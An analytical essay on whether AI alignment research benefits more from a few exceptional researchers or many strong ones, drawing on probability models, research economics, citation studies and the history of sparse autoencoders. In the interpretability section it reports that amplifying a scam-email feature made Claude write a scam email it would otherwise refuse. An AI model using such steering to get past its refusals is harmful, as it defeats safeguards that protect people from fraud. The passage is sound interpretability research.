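If alignment needs a single insight and each of n people independently has a chance p of finding it, the chance that at least one person finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Twenty exceptional researchers with a one per cent chance each would together have about an 18 per cent chance, while five hundred strong researchers with a 0.01 per cent chance each would have about a five per cent chance.

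But if the strong researchers' chance is 0.1 per cent each, the five hundred have a 39 per cent chance and beat the twenty. The two groups break even at about 0.04 per cent. When p is small, the result is close to n times p, so the larger group wins whenever its advantage in numbers exceeds the smaller group's advantage in ability. Five hundred is 25 times twenty, so the smaller group wins only if each exceptional researcher is more than 25 times as likely to succeed as each strong one, and nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of 25.

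The more insights the field needs, the larger the relative advantage of whichever group is ahead. Suppose it needs two separate insights, each as hard as before. The twenty exceptional researchers have a 3.3 per cent chance of finding both, while the five hundred who each have a 0.01 per cent chance of finding any one insight have about a 0.24 per cent chance. The exceptional group's advantage therefore grows from fourfold to fourteenfold when the field needs two insights instead of one.

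John Wentworth's minimum skill level amounts to saying that p is zero for many people, since someone who cannot get started on the core problems has no chance of solving them. Adding more such people doesn't help, so the practical difference between zero and 0.01 per cent is enormous, but we can hardly tell the two apart from a record of failure. If six hundred people try and none succeeds, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below about half a per cent. Ruling out 0.01 per cent with the same confidence would require about thirty thousand people to try and fail. The small number of breakthroughs so far is therefore compatible both with strong researchers being useless and with the field needing many more of them.

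The formula also depends on people failing independently. Suppose the five hundred belong to twenty schools of thought, and the members of each school would all have the same ideas. They then count as twenty people, and their chance of success falls from five per cent to 0.2 per cent. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the economist Trammell (2026), makes the same point about copies of an AI system, whose biases are highly correlated. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently, might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. Newcomers who all took the same course and read the same posts probably have a milder form of this problem, so a recruiter may gain more from one unusual candidate than from several excellent ones who think like the existing staff.

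### Stepping on toes

In growth economists' simplest model of research, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues use to introduce the subject, economic growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers would double growth if their productivity stayed the same.

A more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, allows for diminishing returns. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

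(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and the exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at once. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is one, but less than doubles it if λ is below one, because researchers are "stepping on toes", for example by duplicating each other's work.

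*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates of λ and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 15 per cent, and doubling the speed would take 32 times as many people. The safety field slightly more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, which would have made its progress about 17 per cent faster. An additional researcher would add only a fifth of what the average one contributes. If λ were 0.5 (an illustrative value), the same growth would have made progress about 50 per cent faster, and an additional researcher would add half as much as the average one.

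A low λ weakens the case for recruiting many strong researchers, but it also reduces what an exceptional one adds. Suppose one exceptional researcher counts as a hundred strong ones and joins a field of six hundred strong researchers. Total effort rises by a sixth, but with λ at 0.2 progress speeds up by only three per cent. She can add more only if her work doesn't overlap with everyone else's, perhaps because she finds things they never would.

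We shouldn't rely heavily on the estimate of 0.2. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research effort by labour, which is the relevant measure here. Erdil and colleagues warn that the right measure of effort is often unclear. If someone counts patents, a change in patent law can alter the count without altering the research, and the resulting estimate of λ will be too low. Often no available measure explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0), which economists attribute to poor data rather than to research being pointless. These estimates also come from much larger and older activities than AI safety, where six hundred people may still leave whole topics untouched.

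Models usually treat λ as a constant, which is also a problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does not do this in its model of AI progress. With a constant λ, adding enough people can produce any rate of progress, which Trammell finds implausible. His example is a robot factory that can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it brings in, because people have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing up the work and combining the results. This sets a ceiling like Soares's, except that better tools and organisation can raise it. Trammell thinks research effort has usually been the scarcer of the two in the past, which is mildly encouraging for a field of a few hundred people.

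He also suggests measuring the ceiling directly, by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows what such a test might find. Several AI workers tried to improve a piece of software while the experimenters withheld the instructions that an "advisor" program had written for them. In one round the advisor had proposed three different tasks, but all three workers wrote code for the same feature, and none improved the score. Later, two of them submitted files that were identical except for the name of one label. Human researchers should do better, because they talk to each other and want credit for different things. Still, the example suggests that λ depends partly on management. Someone who keeps six hundred people from doing the same project may be worth more than another few dozen researchers,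 and that person doesn't need to be exceptionally talented.

Soares's visionaries have the opposite problem. They work in such different directions that their results don't help one another, so a coordinator with a list of tasks would do little for them.

### How many apparent advances are real

Assessing Yudkowsky's claim that more money would mostly buy noise requires a model of how people tell good work from bad. Suppose a field completes 1,000 projects, ten of which contain a real advance. Suppose also that readers recognise 80 per cent of the real advances but mistake ten per cent of the other projects for advances. They would see eight real advances and 99 false ones, so only about one apparent advance in thirteen would be real. False advances outnumber real ones mainly because real ones are rare, since readers judge 90 per cent of the other projects correctly.

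Now suppose weaker researchers add a thousand projects, only one of which contains a real advance. Suppose also that the field can follow up only fifty apparent advances and has to choose them at random.

| Case | Real advances noticed | False ones | Real ones among the fifty followed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 projects | 8 | 99 | 3.7 |
| With 1,000 weaker projects added | 8.8 | 199 | 2.1 |
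| The same 2,000, with a false-alarm rate of 2% | 8.8 | 40 | 8.8 |

The newcomers do harm because the field follows up fewer real advances than before, even though there are slightly more to find. All the harm comes from the fixed limit of fifty follow-ups. If the newcomers also helped with checking and the field could follow up a hundred, it would find 4.2 real advances, up from 3.7 before they joined. If the extra thousand projects were as good as the original ones but the limit stayed at fifty, the field would still find 3.7. A field with this problem is short of judges, and recruiting better researchers doesn't help much until it has more judges.

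The bottom row shows the effect of better judgment. Cutting the false-alarm rate from ten per cent to two brings the number of apparent advances within the limit of fifty, so the field follows up every real advance that its readers noticed. The false-alarm rate in alignment could be close to two per cent if Christiano is right that checking research is much easier than producing it, or well above ten per cent if Yudkowsky is right that almost nobody can tell real advances from false ones.

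In the established sciences, the error rates depend on incentives as well as judgment. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes a publication system that rewards novelty over confirmation and so encourages low statistical power and selective reporting. Studies with low power are likely to miss real effects, which lowers the 80 per cent. Selective reporting, where researchers publish only the analyses that worked, raises the ten per cent. Safety researchers can improve both rates without being more skilled, by running larger experiments and reporting their failures.

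### Strong links and weak links

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguishes strong-link problems, where the best work determines the result and the rest hardly matters, from weak-link problems, where the worst part determines the result. Music is a strong-link problem, since you can listen to what you like and ignore everything else. A car is a weak-link problem, since excellent spark plugs won't help if the transmission is broken. Food safety is also a weak-link problem, so inspectors rightly spend their time on the dirtiest factories.

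Mastroianni thinks science is a strong-link problem. Phlogiston and phrenology disappeared while better theories survived, so bad research does little damage in the long run. He therefore dislikes filters such as peer review, which can keep out unusual good work along with the bad. He concedes that bad ideas can use up resources and that better ones sometimes take more than a lifetime to win acceptance. These problems are minor for most sciences, but alignment researchers who expect powerful systems within a few years can't wait for bad ideas to die out.

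One of his readers, who uses research papers at work, objected that some problems depend on average quality. People who want answers to many small practical questions need the ordinary paper to be fairly reliable, and an occasional brilliant one doesn't help them much. Data labelling is often similar, because one excellent labeller can't make up for a large set of careless judgements, and a few bad judgements among many good ones usually do little harm.

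The search for a founding idea in alignment is a strong-link problem, so the best of n and the chance of at least one insight are the right models for it. Putting safety measures into practice looks more like a weak-link problem. An attacker needs only one way to steal a model, and an evaluation team that tests for nine dangerous abilities may miss a tenth. The weak-link problem also applies across companies, because a method that makes AI safe doesn't protect anyone from a company that doesn't use it.

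Boaz Barak's layers of protection combine the two, because one good layer can stop an attack, but any attack that every layer misses gets through.

When a safety plan needs every part to work, improving all the parts slightly can help more than perfecting one. Suppose a plan has fifty such parts, and each works with 95 per cent probability, independently of the others. The plan works about eight per cent of the time. That figure stays at about eight per cent if a brilliant researcher makes one part perfect, but rises to about sixty per cent if competent people raise every part to 99 per cent.

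## Studies of other sciences

Those models use invented numbers. Sociologists and economists have tried to measure some of the real values in physics, biology and mathematics, which have much longer records and many more people than AI safety. Most of the studies rely on citations, because researchers can count millions of them.

### Whose work the best papers use

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre" (translation quoted in The Spectator, 1972). Sociologists turned this into the Ortega hypothesis, which holds that many average scientists prepare the way for the advances of a few. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that leading scientists build mainly on the work of earlier leading scientists.

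Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, tested this on physics by taking the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looking up who had written the works it referenced. According to figures given by the science blog Nintil, 60 per cent of the references were to people at nine leading departments, which employed 21 per cent of physicists, and 70 per cent were to people with at least one award or honour, who made up 26 per cent of physicists. Less important papers showed a similar pattern. The Coles concluded that a small number of physicists do the work on which later discoveries rest, and suggested that physics could perhaps train far fewer people without slowing down.

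The figures count against Ortega's idea less strongly than The Spectator suggested when it reported that the idea had been demolished. On average, a physicist at a leading department received five to six times as many references as one elsewhere. But the physicists elsewhere, who were 79 per cent of the total, still received 40 per cent of the references in these papers. Most of them were probably strong researchers in this report's sense, since few people of average ability become academic physicists. The leading group was also made up of nine whole departments, so it included many more people than a few exceptional researchers.

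The Coles replied that scientists outside the elite are easy to replace. Without Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks, it would have taken some time for someone else to do his work, but a scientist he cited once could have been replaced quickly. The Coles accepted that somebody has to do the lesser work and argued only that plenty of people could.

Stephen Cole later reversed his view on shrinking physics. In *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer (1985) studied a boom and bust in hiring at American physics departments, which appointed many more assistant professors in the early 1960s and then many fewer. If departments had hired weaker people during the boom, a smaller share of those large cohorts should have contributed to the field. But the share whose work received at least one citation within three years of appointment stayed roughly constant between 1963 and 1975.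 Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of contributing scientists rises in proportion to the number who enter the field.

One citation in three years is a low threshold, and the share of people meeting a much higher one might have fallen. Nintil also points out that most newcomers could still have contributed little, since 45 per cent of those appointed between 1963 and 1965 received no citations in eleven years. Physics departments evidently couldn't predict which hires would go uncited, or they presumably wouldn't have hired them.

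Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the Coles' test on a much larger scale, with nearly 870,000 papers from 2003 and almost ten million references. They ranked the papers and the references by how many citations each had received, and counted the top one per cent as highly cited. In the life, health, physical and social sciences alike, highly cited papers referred to highly cited work more often than other papers did, and to middling work less often. If Ortega was right, they should have referred to middling work about as often as other papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

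Bornmann and colleagues also checked whether researchers simply cite papers that are already famous. They looked separately at references from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how many citations they would collect, and found almost the same pattern. This rules out copying from a list of famous papers, but researchers could still be following famous people, whose new papers carry a well-known name from the first day.

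Bornmann and colleagues also concede that a notable share of the references in top papers were to middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without it. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) complicates the Newton hypothesis in another way. It compared how many citations a paper's references had when the paper appeared with how many they had thirty years after publication. The most successful papers seem to have drawn on work that had few citations at the time but became important later. Recognizing such work early is close to what alignment researchers mean by research taste.

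References also leave a lot out. *How Does Knowledge Come By?* (2017) cites a close reading by Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, who found that papers formally credited less than 30 per cent of the work that had influenced them. Nintil doubts that this supports Ortega, because if everyone who used PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, cited its inventors every time, citations would be even more concentrated. *How Does Knowledge Come By?* also treats Wikipedia's success against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as evidence that crowds can do without an elite. But by Nintil's figures, Wikipedia has its own elite, with ten per cent of active users making 90 per cent of the edits.

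The more serious omission is practical help. Ortega was writing about experimental science, which needs technicians, instruments and data, and Bornmann and colleagues admit that citations hardly record these. People who make tools get credit if they publish them. The most cited paper of the twentieth century, by the biochemist Oliver Lowry and his colleagues, describes a way to measure how much protein is in a solution. But an engineer who keeps an experiment running, or someone who labels its data, usually gets an acknowledgement at most. Redwood Research and Anthropic are said to value these jobs, and the citation studies provide very little evidence about them.

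### A few people write most of the papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, about one has ten. If this held exactly and no author wrote more than a hundred papers, authors with at least ten papers would make up 6 per cent of all authors and write 45 per cent of the papers, while those with a single paper would make up 61 per cent and write 19 per cent. In the power-law model above, Lotka's result corresponds to an exponent a of about one, which gives a heavier tail than the exponents used in that model's table.

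Nintil cites a more recent count by John Ioannidis and colleagues, covering about 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Only one per cent published every year, but that group accounts for about 40 per cent of all papers and 87 per cent of those with more than a thousand citations. This is partly because the head of a large laboratory often puts her name on everything it produces.

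Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis looked for the same skew across many occupations in *The Best and the Rest* (2012). Their 198 samples contained 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and a power law fitted nearly all the samples better than a bell curve. James Beck and colleagues objected in 2014 that many of the measures counted rare successes, such as papers in leading journals or award nominations. Such counts are lopsided even when underlying performance follows a bell curve, because most people score zero. Aguinis and two other colleagues examined more samples in 2017 and found that distributions with a thinner tail than a pure power law usually fitted best. Output is very unequal, then, but the top few people may not be as far above everyone else as the power law suggested.

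Large differences in output can also come from smaller differences in talent. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley studied publications and patents at Los Alamos and other laboratories. He suggested that producing a good paper takes about eight separate abilities, including finding a good problem, knowing when to stop and writing up the result, and that output depends on the product of these abilities. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each would then produce about 25 times as much. If Shockley was right, exceptional output may come from someone who is fairly good at all eight. A researcher who lacks one ability, such as writing clearly, could also produce much more with a colleague who supplies it.

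### Small teams and large ones

Organisation may matter as well as talent. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, examined more than fifty million papers, patents and software projects. (*Nature* published a later version in 2019.) They asked whether people who cite a paper also go on citing the earlier work it used. If they don't, the paper has displaced its predecessors and counts as disruptive. If they do, it has developed them. The measure is

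D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the original paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. D ranges from −1 to 1.

Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell by 70 per cent as teams grew from one author to fifty. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top five per cent by citations, but their papers were 72 per cent more likely to be among the most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared each scientist's work in smaller and larger teams and allowed for subject matter. This matters for the argument about ability, because the same person apparently did more disruptive work in smaller teams. But small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive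 than large ones, so funders can't get disruption just by paying for small teams.

*Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) concluded that small teams need access to telescopes. The equivalent for alignment researchers would be access to computing power and the most advanced models, much of which companies control.

Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They argue that it mostly reflects the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely later papers that cite it are to cite one of those references too. This lowers D even if the paper is just as original. Working with about 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as solo authors'. D then rose with team size.

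They also devised a new index that compares a paper with each of its references in turn and averages the results. The mean score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the index on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. If you pick one breakthrough and one ordinary paper at random, the new index ranks the breakthrough higher between 94 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the collection. D does so between 26 and 79 per cent of the time, and random guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time.

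Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), one of whom was on the original team, answered in the same month with *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their example is a 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium atoms. Another group had recently made one from rubidium, so this work extended a discovery without replacing it. The paper scores −0.55 on D but +0.61 on the new index. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the new index's averaging. A famous paper easily overshadows the obscure works it cites, and in a simple average these outweigh the one or two works that mattered. Among 511 Nobel papers, D classed 107 as developing earlier work, and the new index classed all but one of those as disruptive.

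This is a good objection to the new index, but it gives less support to the old result. Lin and colleagues show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams more often write strongly developmental ones. They don't show that small teams more often write disruptive ones, which is the part of the claim relevant to founding a paradigm. Large teams could more often write both kinds. The two groups also disagree about whether D falls as reference lists grow. Both papers are preprints, and it would be unwise to base any view of alignment on team size until somebody else has checked them.

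### Crowding

The harshest claim about strong researchers is that they get in the way. The best available test of this claim is *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly. In electrical engineering, the top one per cent of papers received about nine per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 per cent when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields seldom become highly cited, and those that do don't get there by gradually attracting readers.

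Chu and Evans think that readers with too many papers fall back on well-known works, and that authors have to tie their own papers to those works to get published and read. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) called this plausible, and an immunologist with more than fifty years in his field wrote that the information overload made him uneasy too. This resembles the model above, in which a field can follow up only fifty apparent advances, however many it produces.

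The study counts papers, not researchers, and doesn't measure ability. A hundred brilliant researchers publishing ten papers a year each would produce as many papers as a thousand ordinary ones publishing one each. So if crowding is a problem, part of the remedy is to publish less or summarise better, whoever does the research.

Chu and Evans say they can't rule out a rival explanation. Fields get older as they get larger. A small new field may try several approaches, settle on a fruitful set of central works, and grow because those works give people so much to do. In that case slow turnover is partly a sign of success. People who call alignment pre-paradigmatic also can't easily object that newcomers would entrench a canon, since they don't think one exists.

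### When a star dies

Unlike citation counts, a researcher's death can give some evidence of what a field would have done without that person, because the cause of death usually has little to do with the state of the research.

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, tracked the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by five to eight per cent and did not recover. The decline was largest among those who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt their output more than losing the scientist's labour or connections to journal editors.

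Later studies qualify this. Alexander Oettl (2012) classified scientists who had died by how much they published and how often colleagues thanked them in print. The quality of co-authors' work fell after the death of a very helpful scientist, but the death of a productive one who wasn't especially helpful had no measurable effect. Fabian Waldinger studied the scientists whom the Nazis expelled from German universities and found that losing even very good ones didn't reduce the output of colleagues in the same department. An outstanding scientist's value to others seems to depend on how closely they work together and how helpful that scientist is.

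In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars had lived. Collaborators published less in the affected subfields after the star's death, as in earlier research. But articles by people who had never worked with the star increased, by 8.6 per cent on average in Azoulay and colleagues' 2015 working paper. Many of these people came from other fields. They drew on different literature, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited.

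Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field, since most newcomers entered after the deaths of especially accomplished stars. The stars don't appear to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. However, fewer outsiders came in after a star's death if the star's former collaborators were close-knit or had influence over funding and publication. In Azoulay and colleagues' summary, stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

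So exceptional people can also hinder others' work. This counts against keeping strong researchers out of alignment so that a few leaders can work undisturbed, and it suggests that an unproven newcomer with a different background may be more useful than she looks. But Azoulay and colleagues drew their stars from an elite of almost 13,000 people, about five per cent of academic life scientists, so these were not researchers of von Neumann's rank. The stars' median age at death was 61, so the study is better evidence about losing established leaders than about doing without brilliant people in their twenties.

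### The Soviet mathematicians

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated, and several hundred settled in the United States. They were often very good, and Soviet mathematics, long cut off from the West, had its own strengths in fields such as partial differential equations. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, uses the émigrés' arrival to compare American mathematicians who worked on the topics in which the Soviets were strong with those who didn't.

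The Americans whose topics overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' output made up for the Americans' lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total.

These newcomers displaced others because they were better than many of the people already there, and the discipline had few vacant posts and limited space in its best journals. The displacement is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that additional researchers push others out without adding much. A shortage of jobs can waste the talents of exceptional researchers as easily as those of strong ones.

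The result can be different where newcomers don't have to compete for a fixed number of places. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the fields of Jewish chemists who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States. The refugees attracted new people to their fields. AI safety could resemble either case. Its funding and staff have been growing, but experienced mentors and jobs at established organisations are limited, so an applicant who takes one of those jobs may mainly displace someone else.

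### What an Olympiad score predicts

Trevor Levin suggests that exceptional people already know who they are, from something like a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. This is partly testable. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced the careers of about 4,700 people who competed in the Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications later and 4.5 per cent more citations. Teenage performance therefore predicts research output even within this tiny group, many of whom would look equally brilliant to anyone else.

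The average differences are modest, though. Ten more points, which can separate a bronze medal from a gold one, would go with about 30 per cent more papers and 55 per cent more citations, far less than a hundredfold difference in contribution. The difference is much larger at the very top. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that an Olympiad gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. Even so, the great majority of gold medallists never win a Fields Medal.

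Lacking an Olympiad medal is even less informative than having one. June Huh won a Fields Medal in 2022 without having competed in the Olympiad, and he became serious about mathematics only towards the end of his undergraduate degree. Most countries send at most six contestants a year, and many gifted teenagers have never heard of the competition. It also tests whether someone can solve a well-posed problem in about an hour and a half. Yudkowsky wants people who notice the right problem before anyone has posed it, and no one has shown that the two abilities are correlated.

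Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 per cent less mathematics and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. In a later paper with Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith, they found that medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after allowing for their scores. People who manage to move may already be more ambitious, so emigration probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But many medallists said they couldn't afford to study abroad. Some people who could do exceptional alignment research may likewise be doing other work because they lack money or a visa.

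### A field without a settled paradigm

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mature sciences. Azoulay and colleagues note that biomedical research, the field they studied, has had a unifying framework since the early days of molecular biology, and they warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Alignment researchers disagree about which results count as progress, and they publish much of their work on internet forums that citation databases don't cover.

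Bornmann and colleagues found that the tendency of top papers to build on other top papers was weakest in the social sciences. They suggest that this may be because sociology, economics and similar subjects contain many schools of thought with few connections to one another. Kuhn described a science before its first paradigm in the same way. If alignment is at that stage, it may depend less on a small elite than biology does. This evidence is weak, because the database covered only three per cent of the social scientists' references.

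Nintil's comparison of physics with biology may be more useful. The physicist Lee Smolin thought that perhaps two dozen theorists deserved full support to pursue their own approaches to quantum gravity and quantum theory, where the field has been stuck for decades. The gene-editing method CRISPR, by contrast, changed biology through a series of steps, none of which was a paradigm shift. Biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in bacteria, worked out what they were for, turned them into a tool and improved it. People who expect alignment to resemble quantum gravity will look for a few exceptional theorists, while those who expect it to resemble CRISPR will want many more people making observations.

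The evidence on crowding applies only partly to technical AI safety. With six hundred people, the field is far too small to produce 100,000 papers a year. But many of its papers appear at machine learning conferences, where they compete with papers from a much larger field for the attention of the engineers who would have to use them. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* concluded that the best ways to grow a new field remain unclear.

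Established sciences also have time to recognize good ideas late. Wu and colleagues found that work by one or two authors took much longer to be recognized than work by large teams, with an index of delay four times as high as for teams of ten. Physics can tolerate a twenty-year delay, but alignment may not be able to.

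## Case reports: engineering and interpretability

Citation studies tell us little about engineering, so the history of a single tool is more useful here. Sparse autoencoders split a neural network's activity into separate features, each a recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers went from experimenting on toy networks in September 2022 to studying a commercial model in May 2024. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which publishes statements of who did what.

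### The hypothesis

In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron, although the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

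In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

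Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each neighbour and at −0.81 on the two far corners. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the true feature remains. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active at once, they cancel each other out, and the absent feature between them registers instead. Such errors are tolerable only if they are rare, so this arrangement depends on features seldom being active together.

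Earlier interpretability papers had guessed at superposition, and mathematicians and neuroscientists had studied closely related ideas for years. Elhage and colleagues, who didn't claim to have invented the idea, added an unambiguous demonstration and a theory of when it occurs. According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), this early work needed relatively little engineering. It did need mathematical ability and research taste, since somebody had to see that five features in two dimensions would be worth studying. At most six of the sixteen authors were core contributors.

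### The method

If features are directions, the next step is to find them. The standard method is dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to model how the brain processes images. Olshausen and three colleagues applied a version to a language model in 2021. A sparse autoencoder approximates dictionary learning with less compute, and in 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using one to undo superposition.

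A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, takes the large model's activity x (a long list of numbers) and computes a strength fᵢ for each of a much larger number of features. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise the average of

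‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the model's activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild (3, 4) exactly from the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, with a penalty of 7λ. It could also use the third feature alone at strength 5, with a penalty of 5λ. Using the third feature alone gives a lower loss, so training pushes the autoencoder towards that solution.

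The penalty also makes feature strengths too low. If λ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the third feature has a strength of 4.75 instead of 5, because lowering the strength reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues believe this "shrinkage" significantly harms the method.

None of this mathematics is beyond a good undergraduate, and some of the improvements were modest changes too. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, training could lower the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Researchers at first prevented this by forcing every direction to have length one. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic proposed multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction instead, and two colleagues confirmed that this worked better. Templeton and colleagues count this among the bigger algorithmic improvements,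 and it is the sort of improvement a strong researcher can find.

### A tiny model, then a large one

Two groups reported, within weeks of each other, that the method worked. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four others, including Sharkey, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Training their autoencoders took far less computing power than training the models they studied. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported similar work on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's summary, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

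This near-tie suggests that once the toy models had shown what to look for, the next step did not depend on any one person. The Coles argued the same about most physicists. Cunningham later joined the Anthropic project and co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

Nobody knew whether the method would work on a full-sized model, so Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three autoencoders on activity halfway through the model, with about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at once, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. In a test on ten million tokens (words or parts of words), about 65 per cent of the largest autoencoder's features never became active, leaving about 12 million that did.

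Many of these features were easy to recognise. One was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Others were active for flaws in computer code, flattery or deception. When the researchers forced a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest normal strength, Claude wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can have a feature for lying without lying.

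### The engineering

Anthropic's account of how its team went from studying a one-layer model to studying Claude is mostly about moving data. An autoencoder learns from a record of the activity of the model being studied, and the examples have to be in random order or it will pick up patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling is easy when all the data fits on one processor, but by the time of the one-layer study, the team had 100 billion examples, which took up 100 terabytes.

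Their first solution split the work among many jobs, but every job had to read the entire dataset, which took hours at first and later days. They found a better procedure in a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. Each job reads its own part of the data, shuffles it, and deals it out into, say, a hundred files. Together, the first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order. This hundredth still has to be shuffled, but it is a hundred times smaller than the original dataset. If it's still too big for one machine, the engineers repeat the process.

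Displaying the results was another problem. To see what a feature means, researchers need the passages that activate it most strongly and some random ones that activate it less. The team had to find these for millions of features in 100 million tokens of text. They split the text and the features among many machines, merged the results, and then reorganised the stored activity so that each machine could read only what it needed.

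Anthropic said that large-scale shuffling was not a novel problem. It needed someone competent to solve it quickly, because it was holding up the research. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the researchers, similarly describes the mathematics as relatively simple and spreading an autoencoder across many processors as the real challenge.

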